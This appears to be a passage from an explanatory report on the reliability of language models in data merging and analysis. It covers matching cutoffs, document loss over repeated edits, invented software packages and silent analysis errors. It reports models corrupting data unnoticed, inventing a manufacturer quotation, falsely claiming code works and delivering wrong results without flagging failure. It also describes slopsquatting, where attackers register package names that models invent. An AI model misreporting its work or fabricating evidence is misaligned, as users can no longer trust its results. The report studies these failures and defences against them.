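Part of the problem is the cutoff, the score above which a method accepts a match. Dasanaike chose EnsembleLink's cutoff to give the highest F1 on a small labelled sample. If few records lack a counterpart, linking all of those records wrongly lowers F1 only slightly, so such a cutoff can be too low for a firm that mainly wants to avoid false links. Choosing a cutoff without labels is possible but risky. A fixed cutoff lowered EnsembleLink's F1 by only 1.5 points on average, but by 6.9 points on the voter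 test with missing matches, because the method linked too many voters who had no match.

### Why the studies disagree

Accuracy in the payment test depended heavily on the keys. In the clean version, where references, amounts and names agreed, every model had an F1 of at least 0.97, even though these were 2024 models working on company-style records. They did much worse on the messy version. Dasanaike's results fit this pattern. Models make the most errors where the keys are poor, which is also where they are most useful, because an ordinary join is enough when two files share a reliable customer number.

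Whether the model configures the merge or writes the table itself also matters. GPT-5.2 did not have to reproduce the nearly 75,000 game records in Steiner and Bizer's merge, whereas o1 had to keep 200 customers in context and write every cell. Bodensohn and colleagues found that most models did better when they worked in steps, with GPT-4o getting 70% of the cells right that way and 23% in a single reply.

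*Schemas That Hold* (2026) describes a more recent system built on this division of labour. Models propose how to load scientific tables into a database, software checks and carries out the proposals, and people decide what enters the database. In 20 runs on public biomedical data, the software caught every faulty first proposal, and a person had to repair only one. The software also confirmed that 45.1 million values had arrived in the database. This check rules out copying errors, but a value can be copied correctly into a column whose meaning the model misunderstood.

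Newer models can probably handle larger tables than o1 could, but table size still affects their accuracy. In *Can LLMs Serve as a Data Error Detection Engine?*, Plazotta and Klettke (2026) asked ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, to find planted errors in tables of up to 100,000 values. The models found a smaller share of the errors as the tables grew. Merging is a different task, but it also requires a model to keep track of a long table. Laban and colleagues measured losses when models repeatedly rewrote documents, which also suggests that it's safer to let software copy the data.

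It is less clear how much accuracy falls on private data. Steiner and Bizer tested only public data and call GPT-5.2's performance on proprietary data an open question. The SAP results suggest that accuracy would fall, but SAP tables are also wider, emptier and more cryptic than public ones, so the data being private is only one possible cause. Some of the necessary knowledge may not be written down. Bodensohn and colleagues report that companies add their own columns without documenting them, or use a standard column for something else.

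Repeating the SAP experiments with current models would help settle this. Until then, a firm can reasonably expect a model to configure a merge of simple, descriptive tables about as well as a student would. It would need to test a sample of its own records before expecting the same from undocumented tables. Bodensohn and colleagues didn't measure how well SAP specialists do on the same tasks, so the models' low scores don't show that people would do better.

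### What a score means in rows

A merge with an F1 of 0.937 can match the human standard and still contain hundreds of errors. Suppose that two files have 10,000 true matches and that a matcher has a precision and a recall of 0.937. It would find 9,370 of the true matches and miss 630. Those 9,370 would be 93.7% of the links it proposes, so it would also propose 630 false links. If precision and recall were both 0.916, the average F1 for the students' labels, there would be 840 false links and 840 missed ones.

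The same F1 can also come from very different mixtures of errors:

| Precision | Recall | F1 | False links | Missed links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.937 | 0.937 | 0.937 | 630 | 630 |
| 0.990 | 0.889 | 0.937 | about 90 | about 1,110 |
| 0.889 | 0.990 | 0.937 | about 1,240 | 100 |

A firm that merges payments should usually prefer the second row. Missed links leave payments unassigned, and a clerk can look for the owners of those payments if the merge lists them. False links put money in the wrong accounts and don't appear on any list. A stricter cutoff produces fewer false links but more missed ones, and the firm can have a person review the pairs near the cutoff.

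Test scores may also be too optimistic because many tests use preselected pairs. Steiner and Bizer tested their matchers on at most 1,000 pairs per combination of files, but the full merges had up to 837,000 candidate pairs. A matcher that wrongly accepts one in 1,000 non-matching pairs would produce about one false link in a 1,000-pair test and more than 800 in the largest merge. In Dasanaike's product data, Fuzzylink's F1 was 0.917 on product pairs but 0.704 on whole product tables, though most of that loss came from missed matches rather than false links.

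These errors may not show up in totals. For example, a firm might have 10,000 customers who have each made one payment and 1,000 who have paid nothing. If the matcher credits 630 of the payments to 630 different customers who haven't paid, as in merge (d), the merged table still shows 1,000 customers without a payment, and the total amount paid is still correct. But if the firm sends reminders to those 1,000 customers, 630 will go to people who have paid.

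### How false links bias later estimates

Analysts often merge files in order to compare groups, and false links tend to make groups look more alike. Suppose customers with a premium contract spend $200 a month on average and an equal number of standard customers spend $100. If 6.3% of the links are false and connect customers to random spending records, those records average $150. The premium group's average becomes 0.937 × $200 + 0.063 × $150, or $196.85. The standard group's becomes $103.15, and the gap shrinks from $100 to $93.70. In general, when false links are random:

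estimated gap = (1 − share of false links) × true gap

The same shrinkage affects the slope of a simple regression, which estimates how much one quantity changes with another. A larger file doesn't correct this, because the share of false links stays the same and the estimate only becomes more precise around the wrong value.

In practice, false links are rarely random. A matcher confuses records that resemble each other, such as those of a father and son with the same name or two branches of one firm. If the confused records show similar spending, the bias will be smaller than the formula predicts. The bias can be larger, or go in the opposite direction, if the errors follow a pattern related to the question being studied. For example, a matcher that assigns stray payments to customers who have none may hide the late payers that a study is trying to identify.

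Missed links also cause bias if some groups are harder to match. FastLink found only about 4% of the true matches for names written in other scripts. A study that used it to link records in immigrants' original script to English records would lose nearly all of the immigrants' records, and researchers could learn little about the group from the rest.

Dasanaike examines a related task, guessing people's race from their names, where the errors are in group membership rather than links between records. A standard statistical method classified some minority voters as white, more often in wealthier neighbourhoods, which made racial gaps in turnout look smaller than they were. A common correction made the gaps look too large. Dasanaike also computed intervals meant to express the uncertainty in another classifier's guesses. They contained the true gap in only five of twelve cases for turnout and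 income, and in none of six for party registration, because they don't account for systematic errors.

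## What is lost when a model rewrites a document itself

A false link leaves the source files intact, so a firm that discovers it can run the merge again. A model that rewrites a file itself can also damage entries nobody asked it to change, and people may then keep using the damaged copy. Laban and colleagues measured this kind of loss in April 2026 with a benchmark called DELEGATE-52. After 20 edits, the best of the 19 models tested scored 80.9 out of 100 for preserving the original content. Most of the loss came from a few very bad edits. It is less clear how much would occur in ordinary work, with better software around the model and somebody checking.

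### Measuring loss with a round trip

Grading an edit normally requires a correct version to compare it with, and experts would need a very long time to write one for each of thousands of edits in 52 fields. Laban and colleagues instead have the model undo its own edit. For example, the model splits an accounting ledger into one file per expense category, then merges those files back into a single ledger in a new session. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger, so any difference in content counts as loss.

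If s is the original ledger and M(document; instruction) is whatever the model returns, one round trip looks like this:

split files: t = M(s; "split by category")

rebuilt ledger: s′ = M(t; "merge the files")

reconstruction score = sim(s, s′)

The function sim compares the two ledgers and gives a number between 0 and 1, which the published scores express as a percentage.

The next round trip starts from the rebuilt ledger and uses a different pair of instructions. A full chain has ten round trips, or 20 edits, and every score compares the current ledger with the first version. If the model drops three entries in the second round trip, they will normally stay missing for the rest of the chain, because each session starts with only the current files and the new instruction.

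The benchmark has 310 sets of real documents and 2,125 pairs of edits. Each set has about seven pairs, so some appear twice in a chain. The documents are short, at 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Each set also includes distractor files, which cover a related topic but are irrelevant to the edits.

For each field, Laban and colleagues wrote a program that splits a document into its parts, such as the entries of a ledger or the ingredients and steps of a recipe, and compares their content. Differences in spacing or quotation marks don't lower the score. They tested each program by deleting parts of a document and requiring the score to fall at least in proportion. If 20 of 100 entries are deleted, the score has to be 80 or lower. Because the score can fall by more than the share of entries lost, a score of 80 doesn't necessarily mean that a fifth of the entries are wrong.

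They also tried simpler comparisons, including asking GPT-5.4 to rate how well a document had been preserved. Its ratings correlated with the programs' scores at 0.63, but at only 0.47 when the damaged document was about as long as the original. Models acting as judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly because the text looked similar to the originals. A person skimming a rebuilt ledger could easily make the same mistake.

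### A few bad edits cause most of the loss

An average score of 80.9 suggests that every document slowly wears away, but the individual runs look quite different. In many round trips the model restored the document almost perfectly, and in a few it lost a large part of it. Laban and colleagues call a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip a critical failure:

| Model | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a critical failure | Share of loss from critical failures |
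|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.9 | 38% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.1 | 50% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5 | 55% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1 | 61% | 83% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5 | 69% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5 | 80% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 14.7 | 96% | 96% |

Critical failures lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by an average of 19.2 points per run. Only 38% of its runs had one, so those runs must have lost about 50 points each. The same calculation gives 54 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 48 for GPT-5.4. Scores sometimes recovered a little afterwards, so the final documents were slightly better than these figures imply. Still, a user of one of these models would probably get back either a nearly intact document or one with about half its content damaged.

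This makes experience a poor guide. Someone who has watched a model handle five edits perfectly may reasonably start to trust it, but the sixth could ruin the file. GPT-5.4 had a critical failure in the first round trip in 14% of runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 6.5%. The stronger models mainly fail later and less often, but their failures are no less severe.

Python was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving it almost without loss. This is encouraging for people who let models edit their programs, but it is little evidence about whether a new program will merge two files correctly, since a model can preserve every line of a program that joins on the wrong column.

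The evidence on tables is mixed. In single round trips with GPT-5.2, documents with repeated patterns and many numbers were preserved better than ordinary prose, which should favour ledgers and customer lists. But structured records, which include accounting ledgers, averaged 91.5, the second-lowest average of any category. Everyday documents averaged 89.9, and science and engineering files averaged 97.3.

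### Missing entries and altered entries

Stronger models also damage documents differently, mostly by corrupting content rather than deleting it. Laban and colleagues counted the parts of each document before and after a round trip. They classed any shortfall in the count as deletion and the rest of the lost score as corruption, meaning that the part was present but wrong. Deletion accounted for 70–73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, two of the weakest models, but 22–27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

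Counting entries doesn't detect when an invented entry replaces a lost one. If a ledger loses five real payments and gains five fictitious ones, the number of entries stays the same, so the method classes the whole loss as corruption. The deletion figures are therefore a minimum. In a second analysis that labelled individual failures, deletion accounted for 28% of Claude Opus 4.6's failures and 43% of GPT-4o's. The difference between the models was smaller than in the first analysis but in the same direction.

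This progress makes the remaining errors harder to spot. A checker is more likely to notice that a ledger has shrunk from 200 entries to 150 than that 50 of its amounts are wrong. DELEGATE-52 shows that silent damage is common in long chains of edits, but it doesn't give a rate for hallucination, because its corruption category also includes ordinary errors such as duplicated content, faulty arithmetic and entries in the wrong order.

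In almost 15,000 single round trips that Laban and colleagues ran with GPT-5.2, splitting and merging correlated most strongly with low scores, followed by classification. These operations require the model to keep track of the whole document, and an entry can disappear or end up in the wrong file. Edits to individual pieces of text went better.

But the correlation was only −0.08, so knowing that an edit involves splitting or merging barely helps predict its score. Scores also fell as the number of operations in one request rose, though that correlation was even weaker, at −0.04. GPT-5.2 averaged 94.0 on edits with one operation and 82.6 on those with five, which is some reason to ask for a complicated merge in separate steps. However, separate steps also mean more rewrites, and the benchmark doesn't show which effect would be larger.

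### Longer documents, extra files and varied edits

The size of the document made a large difference, especially late in the chain. Laban and colleagues took one document from each of five fields, including a ledger and a spreadsheet, and cut it to several lengths. GPT-5.4 then carried out the same edits on each version:

| Document size in tokens | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
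|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.3 | 95.9 | 91.4 |
| 2,000 | 98.4 | 91.9 | 89.9 |
| 4,000 | 94.1 | 83.1 | 79.0 |
| 6,000 | 98.7 | 84.0 | 72.3 |
| 8,000 | 94.1 | 74.2 | 67.4 |
| 10,000 | 90.1 | 72.2 | 59.9 |

With only five documents, single scores are noisy. After two edits, for example, the 6,000-token versions did better than the 1,000-token ones, but the pattern is clear after 20 edits. A company's 50,000-row table, at ten tokens per row, would have 500,000 tokens, 50 times as many as the largest document tested. These results can't predict an exact score for such a table, but the trend gives no reason to let a model type it out.

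Distractor files in the folder did little harm at first. After two edits, GPT-5.4 scored 94.3 with them and 94.7 without them. After 20 edits, the difference had grown to more than six points (71.5 with them and 77.8 without), so a short trial would have understated the harm.

Loss continued in longer chains, but more slowly. Laban and colleagues extended some chains to 100 edits by repeating the same instructions, and GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7.

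The variety of edits probably matters more than their number. GPT-5.4 finished at about 87 after repeating one pair of instructions for ten round trips, but at 67 after working through different pairs on the same documents. Each new kind of edit can introduce a new kind of error. A monthly job that applies the same change to a file may therefore be safer than a week of different requests from five colleagues.

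*Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) describes a related experiment, in which models passed a message along a chain without editing it. Strong models told to reproduce the content faithfully didn't gradually lose it, which fits the idea that varied editing does more damage than copying. The researchers also planted an error in chains with a weak model. The error was still there three steps later in 83–100% of chains, depending on the format, so weak models evidently can't be relied on to correct an earlier mistake.

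### How far the results apply to real work

Most of the scores come from models that received the documents as text and wrote out new versions, which many users of coding agents already avoid. Laban and colleagues therefore gave four OpenAI models a basic harness with tools for reading, writing and deleting files and for running Python. After 20 edits, scores were six points lower on average with the tools than without them. GPT-5.4 dropped from 71.5 to 68.3 and GPT-4.1 from 49.5 to 40.4, even though the models could now leave distractor files unopened, and mostly did.

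The harness was simple, and Laban and colleagues say they hadn't optimised it. In a comment about their study on the forum Hacker News, Willison described the read and write tools as "just round-tripping with an extra step". The harness lacked a tool, common in coding agents, that replaces one passage and leaves the rest of the file alone. Willison acknowledged that a model could have made such replacements in Python, but GPT-5.4 wrote out files directly about as often as it used code. Another commenter, who develops coding tools, doubted that replacing passages is more accurate than rewriting a whole file.

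Willison's objection is persuasive for content that an edit leaves untouched. If software changes one entry and copies the other 199, the model cannot alter those 199, though its new entry can still be wrong. Reorganising the whole ledger leaves few passages untouched, so a replacement tool would help less with splitting and merging than with correcting a supplier's address.

Microsoft also says in its clarification that the basic harness doesn't represent commercial systems built for particular tasks. It calls DELEGATE-52 a stress test and diagnostic tool, and says the scores don't measure task completion or user satisfaction. But it stands by the main result, a loss of roughly 19–34% over 20 edits for strong models and under 1% for Python.

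Some later work supports the idea that the surrounding software matters. *EditPPT* (2026) edits slides by identifying the objects to change, using a restricted set of tools to change them, and validating the result. With this system, a fairly small open model came close to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at completing the requested edits. The experiments don't separate the effect of ready-made tools from that of letting the model write code, and each system was run only once per task. *LEDGER* (2026) retrieves only the parts of a document that depend on the planned change, so the model needn't process all of it. Neither system's results come from DELEGATE-52, so they can't show how many of the lost points better software would recover.

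The main scores are also weak evidence about merges that a short program can do, because a model that only writes the program doesn't retype the data. DELEGATE-52 is more relevant when the model has to read and judge each entry, such as when it sorts expenses into categories based on free-text descriptions.

Every edit in the benchmark must be reversible. Data fusion can't be reversed unless the model records the values it discards. The benchmark uses records like this for some edits, for example a separate file that stores the original order of the sections.

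A round trip can also miss errors that would matter to the user. Suppose the model puts a hotel bill in the file for office supplies. Merging the files returns the bill to the ledger and gives a perfect score, but anyone who had used the separate files would have had the wrong totals. A model could even score 100 by returning the ledger unchanged both times. Laban and colleagues checked for this by having GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 individual edits. It judged that the models had attempted at least part of the task in 93.8% of them, but had done only part of it in 16.7%. Partial edits are easier to undo, so the scores may be somewhat too high. A low score also doesn't show whether the edit or its reversal went wrong.

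Nobody looked at the documents between edits. This suits a study of unattended work, but it makes the final scores a poor estimate of the results when people or programs check along the way. The damage tends to come in large drops, so a check after each edit could often catch something substantial. In a 200-entry ledger, a program that counts entries and adds up amounts would detect 20 missing payments. As with merge (d), it would miss a payment credited to the wrong party, and altered entries make up more of the damage as models improve.

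The study has no human baseline either, so it can't settle the parity argument. An accountant would probably cut and paste the entries instead of retyping them, and so lose few, but might put some in the wrong category. The score could miss those mistakes in the same way as the hotel bill.

There appear to be no independent replications of DELEGATE-52, or published scores on its tasks for models released since April 2026 or for a better harness. Newer benchmarks test edits to office files, but they measure different things. In *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), one of three agents scored 90 out of 100 on each of the first four easy tasks and failed the strict check on all four. This shows that a high partial-credit score can hide a failure, but the tasks don't form long chains. *WordEval* (2026), which tests edits to Word documents, cautions that high scores on its controlled tasks don't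 imply safe behaviour in long workflows.

Newer models would probably score higher than those in the study. The score rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, which came out 16 months later. If that progress has continued, the average losses are already out of date. Losses may still be concentrated in a few bad edits, since this was true of all 19 models, from the weakest to the best.

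## Packages, functions and claims that generated code invents

A model that writes a program to merge data avoids most of the damage caused by rewriting the data itself, but it can invent packages or functions that the program relies on. Most invented names cause an error as soon as somebody installs or runs the code. However, an attacker may have registered an invented package name, so that installing it succeeds, and a false claim about working code produces no error.

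### What a program can invent

Programmers rarely write everything themselves. They download packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published, from a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Their programs then call functions from these packages, set parameters such as the column to join on, and read fields from the data. A model can invent any of these, and it can also claim to carry out an algorithm that cannot exist:

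| Invention | Example | What usually happens |
|---|---|---|
| Package | `require('@opentelemetry/auto')` | Installation or import fails |
| Function | `payments.fuzzy_merge(customers)` | The program stops at this line |
| Parameter | `payments.merge(customers, keep_unmatched=True)` | The program stops at this line |
| Data field | `payments["currency"]`, when the file has no such column | The program stops at this line |
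| Impossible algorithm | `len(set(customer_ids))  # exact count in constant memory` | The program runs, but the comment is false |

The package comes from a Claude Haiku 4.5 answer reproduced in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026). The next two lines misuse pandas, a real Python package for tables, which has a merge function but neither of these features. The last line counts the customers correctly, but an exact count of distinct customers needs more memory as their number grows, and this program stores every customer number it reads.

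An invented field can also go unnoticed. If the program reads it with `record.get("currency", "USD")`, Python returns "USD" for every record, because none of them has that field. The program then treats all payments as dollars without raising an error.

Researchers classify these inventions differently, which affects what a hallucination rate includes. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024), an early classification based on manual analysis, found that conflicts with the user's requirements were especially common. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, summarise that classification's three categories: conflicts with the user's request, with the surrounding code, and with established knowledge. An invented package belongs in the last category.

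*Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies hallucinations by the failure a user can observe. The code may break the rules of the language, crash, run without doing what the user wanted, or be insecure, inefficient or hard to maintain. Merge (b), which lost customer 104 to an inner join, is a hallucination by this definition, but Dasu and colleagues would call it an ordinary error. The same set of programs will therefore have a higher hallucination rate under Lee and Song's broader definition.

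Dasu and colleagues also distinguish things that can never exist from things that don't exist now. No software will ever shrink every possible file without losing information. A missing package belongs to the second group, which creates the security problem because anyone can publish the package later.

### How often models invent packages

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen and colleagues, 2025), the best-known measurement, tested 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024. According to Churilov, the team collected 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. The questions came partly from the programming forum Stack Overflow and partly from a language model. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different names, and 81% of those names appeared in only one model's output.

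Churilov put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026, collected almost 200,000 answers and later checked the package names against the live registries. The share of invented packages was 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.8% for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, and 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented package. Every model had a higher rate for Python, a common choice for data merging, than for JavaScript.

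The best commercial model in the earlier study, GPT-4 Turbo, already had a rate of 3.6%, so commercial models have improved little since 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, now does about as well as the commercial ones, although one model isn't enough evidence that open models in general have caught up.

Even this small improvement may come from better counting. A package's name can differ from the name used to import it. For example, a Python user installs *scikit-learn* but writes `import sklearn`. Churilov's earlier versions counted many such correct imports as inventions and used outdated package lists, which gave rates of 4.6–6.1% for the same answers. If Spracklen and colleagues' counts have similar faults, the newer models may be no better than the average commercial model of 2024.

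Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, identified another cause of overcounting. Modules that come with Python, such as `math`, aren't on PyPI, so a simple check counts them as invented. Recognising these modules lowered the measured Python hallucination rate in their experiment from 32.3% to 24.7%. Churilov found no such names among the candidates, so this error doesn't affect every study.

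Djire and colleagues tested eight small open models with one to eight billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. These models can run on an organisation's own computers, but they invented many more packages. When the researchers asked for a list of useful packages in one of four programming languages, an average of 29.7% of the names didn't exist. The rate ranged from 7.6% for Mistral 7B on JavaScript to 63.1% for Qwen 1.5B on Rust, a language for fast, low-level software.

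Zheng and colleagues studied only Rust, whose packages are called crates. They took 2,794 programming tasks from Stack Overflow, the code-sharing site GitHub and a language model, and gave them to six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus. Of the 48,494 crate references in the resulting code, 22.2% matched no known crate. Gemini had the lowest rate, at 16.2%, and Claude the highest, at 26.9%.

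This rate isn't comparable with Churilov's. Nearly half of the names counted as invented were real parts of Rust's standard library that the model had treated as separate crates. Some of the most frequent, such as "tu32" and "thashset", look like the Rust names u32 and HashSet with a stray letter in front, so the software that extracted the names may have misread the code.

The evidence is also mixed on whether larger models invent less. In Djire and colleagues' experiment, the larger of two models from the same family had a hallucination rate 18 to 20 percentage points lower. Zheng and colleagues found almost no difference between Qwen2.5-Coder versions with 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, and Churilov found that Haiku 4.5 did better than the larger Sonnet 4.6. Users therefore can't assume a larger model will solve the problem.

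### Requests that cannot be met

Users can also lead a model to invent things by asking for something that doesn't exist, perhaps because they misremembered a package name or copied it from another model's answer. Dasu and colleagues tested this with 270 requests that no correct program could satisfy. Some named packages that nobody had published, and others asked for mathematically impossible results. They added 91 similar requests that had a solution, to detect models that refuse everything.

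The 17 models, all open and with between 6.7 billion and 671 billion parameters, wrote hallucinated code for 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. For the remaining 15%, they gave a sound answer, for instance by correcting a misspelled name. The best model, MiniMax-M3, hallucinated on 23% of requests and the worst, CodeLlama 7B, on 90%. The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 solvable requests.

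Larger models were much better at recognising theoretical impossibility than at recognising that a plausible package or feature didn't exist:

| Model size | Theoretically impossible | Plausible but nonexistent | npm packages and Rust crates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14–32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

(The last column is a subset of the one before it.) A model can learn from textbooks that certain algorithms are impossible, but no textbook lists every unused package name. Models caught misspelled names of real packages 86% of the time but accepted correctly spelled fictional npm packages 94% of the time. The smaller models also ran in a compressed form, which may explain part of the difference between model sizes.

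The wording of the request also mattered, with models hallucinating on 64% of requests for an example for internal documentation but only 43% of requests from someone learning the language. Each request had only one wording, so this comparison is less reliable than a direct experiment. Still, it may help to ask a model "Is there a package that does this?" before telling it to use one.

These rates are much higher than a user should expect in ordinary work, because every request contained a trap. On the solvable requests, 5% of answers contained a hallucination. Dasu and colleagues didn't test closed models, which may do better.

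### When an attacker registers the name

An invented package normally fails to install because the installation program can't find its name in the registry. An invented function or parameter usually fails when that line runs. Dasu and colleagues classified 77% of the hallucinations about plausible but nonexistent things as failing during installation, import or use. However, the failure can come late. If an invented function handles only refunds, the program may work for months until the first refund.

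Attackers can prevent this error message. They ask models many programming questions, collect the package names that the models invent, and publish malicious packages under those names. When a model later suggests one of the names and someone tries to install it, the installation succeeds and the attacker's code runs on their computer. The code may run before the merging program starts, because packages can execute code during installation. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

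Languages differ in how directly a package name in the code leads to an installation. Zheng and colleagues point out that Rust downloads a crate only if the project's dependency file lists it, so mentioning an invented crate in the code isn't enough to trigger a download.

The attack is practical because models invent the same names repeatedly. Churilov found 104 names that all five models had invented. A hostile package with one of these names could reach users of several AI companies. Attackers cannot use all 104, because registries block some names and reserve others. For example, the prefix *@opentelemetry* already has an owner, so outsiders cannot publish under it.

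Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 invented names became real packages within about six months. One contained malware, and npm removed it. Churilov didn't inspect most of the 25, and researchers sometimes reserve such names to keep attackers out. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages before the tests. Neither finding shows that an attacker chose a name because a model had invented it, or that anyone installed a package on a model's advice.

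The list of names that all five models invented was accidentally public for six months, which let Churilov test whether publishing such names attracts attackers. One of the published names was registered, about the same rate as for unpublished names. But the experiment was so small that it could have detected only a large increase, to roughly one name in ten.

Checking that a package name exists is a weak defence against this attack. The check catches unregistered names, which would normally fail to install anyway, but it passes a hostile package as soon as the attacker publishes it. It also passes real packages that do something else. For example, MiniMax-M2.7 recommended a PyPI package for reading oscilloscope files that is actually unrelated machine-learning software from 2015.

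A better registry check covers the package's age, publisher, number of users and any malware reports. A new package with no users is suspicious, but it may be legitimate, and attackers can fake some of these details.

Approved package lists are stricter. Somebody vets each package, and the harness blocks installation of everything else, so an invented name fails whether or not an attacker has registered it. But somebody has to maintain the list and consider requests for new packages. The approach fits the case for built-in checks, since people judge each package once and software applies their decision to every installation.

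Organisations can also pin versions by recording the exact release of each package and often a fingerprint of its files. Later installations then use the same code, so an attacker can't slip in a hostile update. But pinning doesn't help if the first version was hostile, which is why it works best with an approved list.

A person who only reads the code may easily miss an invented package. MiniMax-M3 attributed a nonexistent package for cleaning web content to Microsoft and gave an installation command and a list of options for it. A reader who trusts Microsoft would have little reason to look it up.

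### False claims about working code

Registry checks can't detect inventions that appear only in comments or explanations. In Dasu and colleagues' experiment, 43% of hallucinations were false claims about code that would run. The share was 80% when the request was theoretically impossible and 18% when it involved something plausible but nonexistent. In the latter cases, the model typically wrote ordinary code and attached the fictional name to it.

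Models can support these claims with convincing but invented evidence. One request relied on Intel processors always writing a 64-byte block of memory in one indivisible step, which Intel doesn't guarantee. The model gpt-oss 120B invented a quotation from Intel's manual and wrote a program based on it. Such a program could pass every test and still occasionally corrupt data when two processes use the same memory.

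The same thing can happen in a merge:

`customers.merge(payments, how="left")  # keeps every customer and every payment`

The function and its parameter are real, but a left join keeps every row of only the first table. Customer 104 stays in the result, while the $30 from customer 105 is lost. The comment makes this harder to notice, because a reviewer who isn't sure how left joins work may believe it. A program that compared the $170 in the payment file with the $140 in the result would find the missing money without interpreting the comment.

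In 13% of hallucinations, the model solved a different problem or dropped one of the user's conditions without flagging the change. Such code can be correct for the problem it solves, so a reviewer has to compare it with the original request. This supports the argument that someone who knows what the work is for should check it, though a test based on the request might also catch the mistake.

In 19% of hallucinations, the answer included a warning that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, but the model wrote the code anyway. For the three models with the lowest hallucination rates, the figure was 29%. Dasu and colleagues suggest that software could hold back the code whenever an answer contains such a warning. They didn't test this, and it would miss the two-thirds of hallucinations that the models presented with full confidence.

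### Retrieval and self-checking

Retrieval gives a model relevant reference material before it answers, so that it needn't rely on what it remembers from training. Djire and colleagues searched each language's package registry for entries related to the task and added the five best results to the request. Averaged over the eight small models, the share of invented packages changed as follows:

| Language | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
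|---|---|---|
| Python | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| JavaScript | 23.4% | 36.1% |
| Ruby | 35.1% | 11.7% |
| Rust | 38.2% | 13.3% |

The overall average fell from 29.7% to 18.1%, the largest drop among the seven methods. But retrieval made seven of the eight models worse on JavaScript. Djire and colleagues suspect a problem with the search index or its settings. An organisation should therefore test retrieval on its own tasks before relying on it.

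Zheng and colleagues found that retrieval had much smaller effects. It lowered the rate of invented crates by 1.9 percentage points for one model and 1.0 for another, and raised it by 0.3 for a third. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Djire and colleagues asked for a list of packages, which a model can copy from the search results. Zheng and colleagues asked for complete programs, where many mistakes were misplaced references to the standard library. Since people who merge data usually want a program, the smaller effects may better predict how much retrieval would help them.

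Asking the model to check and revise its own answer also helps a little. This reduced the average rate from 29.7% to 25.6% in Djire and colleagues' tests, and the Rust rates by 2.2 to 3.3 percentage points in Zheng and colleagues' tests. However, always choosing the most probable next word gave the same 25.6% average without extra rounds of checking. *PackMonitor* (2026) instead monitors package names while the model generates them.

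Retrieval was more useful when the request itself contained a fictional package. With retrieval, an average of 38% of the Python packages that the small models named didn't exist, down from 73% without it. Retrieval also depends on the registry, so once an attacker has published a package, the search may present it to the model as real.

All these measurements concern package names, so they provide little evidence of how well documentation prevents invented functions and parameters. Dasu and colleagues describe two tools for correcting invented functions. De-Hallucinator retrieves real function references and has the model write the code again. A program by Khati and colleagues compares each function call with the functions in the package and replaces an invented one with the real function whose name is most similar. This second method could make matters worse if the replacement does something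 different, because a program that would have stopped with an error would instead run and return a wrong result.

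## Analyses that run without an error message and are wrong

A program that calls an invented function usually stops, so its user learns that something is wrong. Most failed analyses by data agents give no such signal. Yan and colleagues examined 580 runs in which DS-STAR, a data analysis agent, had scored zero. In 405 of them (69.8%), the agent delivered a normal-looking but wrong result without reporting a failure.

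The 69.8% is a share of DS-STAR's failures. Across all 1,054 tasks it attempted, DS-STAR made a silent error in 38%. The true share may be higher, because the audit covered only runs that scored zero and some tasks give partial credit. A merged table with a few wrong rows could have scored above zero and been left out of the count.

### Five kinds of silent error

The tasks came from three benchmarks. KramaBench has 104 questions that require an agent to find and combine files on subjects such as archaeology, wildfires and law. DA-Code has 500 tasks in data preparation, exploration and machine learning, and DABStep has 450 questions about financial data. DS-STAR already has some protection against errors because it analyses the files before it starts and repeatedly checks its own work.

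Yan and colleagues put each silent error into one of five categories. The most common was wrong scope or selection, for example when an agent uses the wrong file, period or group of customers. It affected 17.6% of the tasks for which DS-STAR delivered a result. Wrong transformations, such as faulty joins, affected 12.4%. The other three categories were wrong calculations, wrong output (such as a result of the wrong type) and fabricated or unsupported data, which together affected 11.8%.

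Fabricated data therefore accounts for only part of that 11.8%. Most of the silent errors were probably ordinary mistakes, which a checker who looks only for invented values would miss.

The study's two faulty joins show why such errors are easy to overlook. When the agent combined two top-five rankings without a pairing condition, the database paired each row of one with every row of the other, which gave 25 rows. Every value was real, but only five pairings were correct. Because the join repeats every value five times, a later step that averaged one of the rankings would still have given the correct result, while a total would have been five times too large.

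In the other case, an inner join dropped a year, which happens if the year is missing from one table or written differently there. Suppose a firm spent $100,000, $110,000, $190,000 and $120,000 in four successive years. Its average annual spending was $130,000, but without the third year the program reports $110,000. That figure looks just as plausible, and the remaining three rows are correct.

### How RADAR checks an operation

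Yan and colleagues built a system called RADAR to expose some of these errors while the agent is still working. RADAR makes the agent state each operation in a fixed form, records what the data looked like before and after, and compares the next operation with that record. It doesn't check whether the final answer is right.

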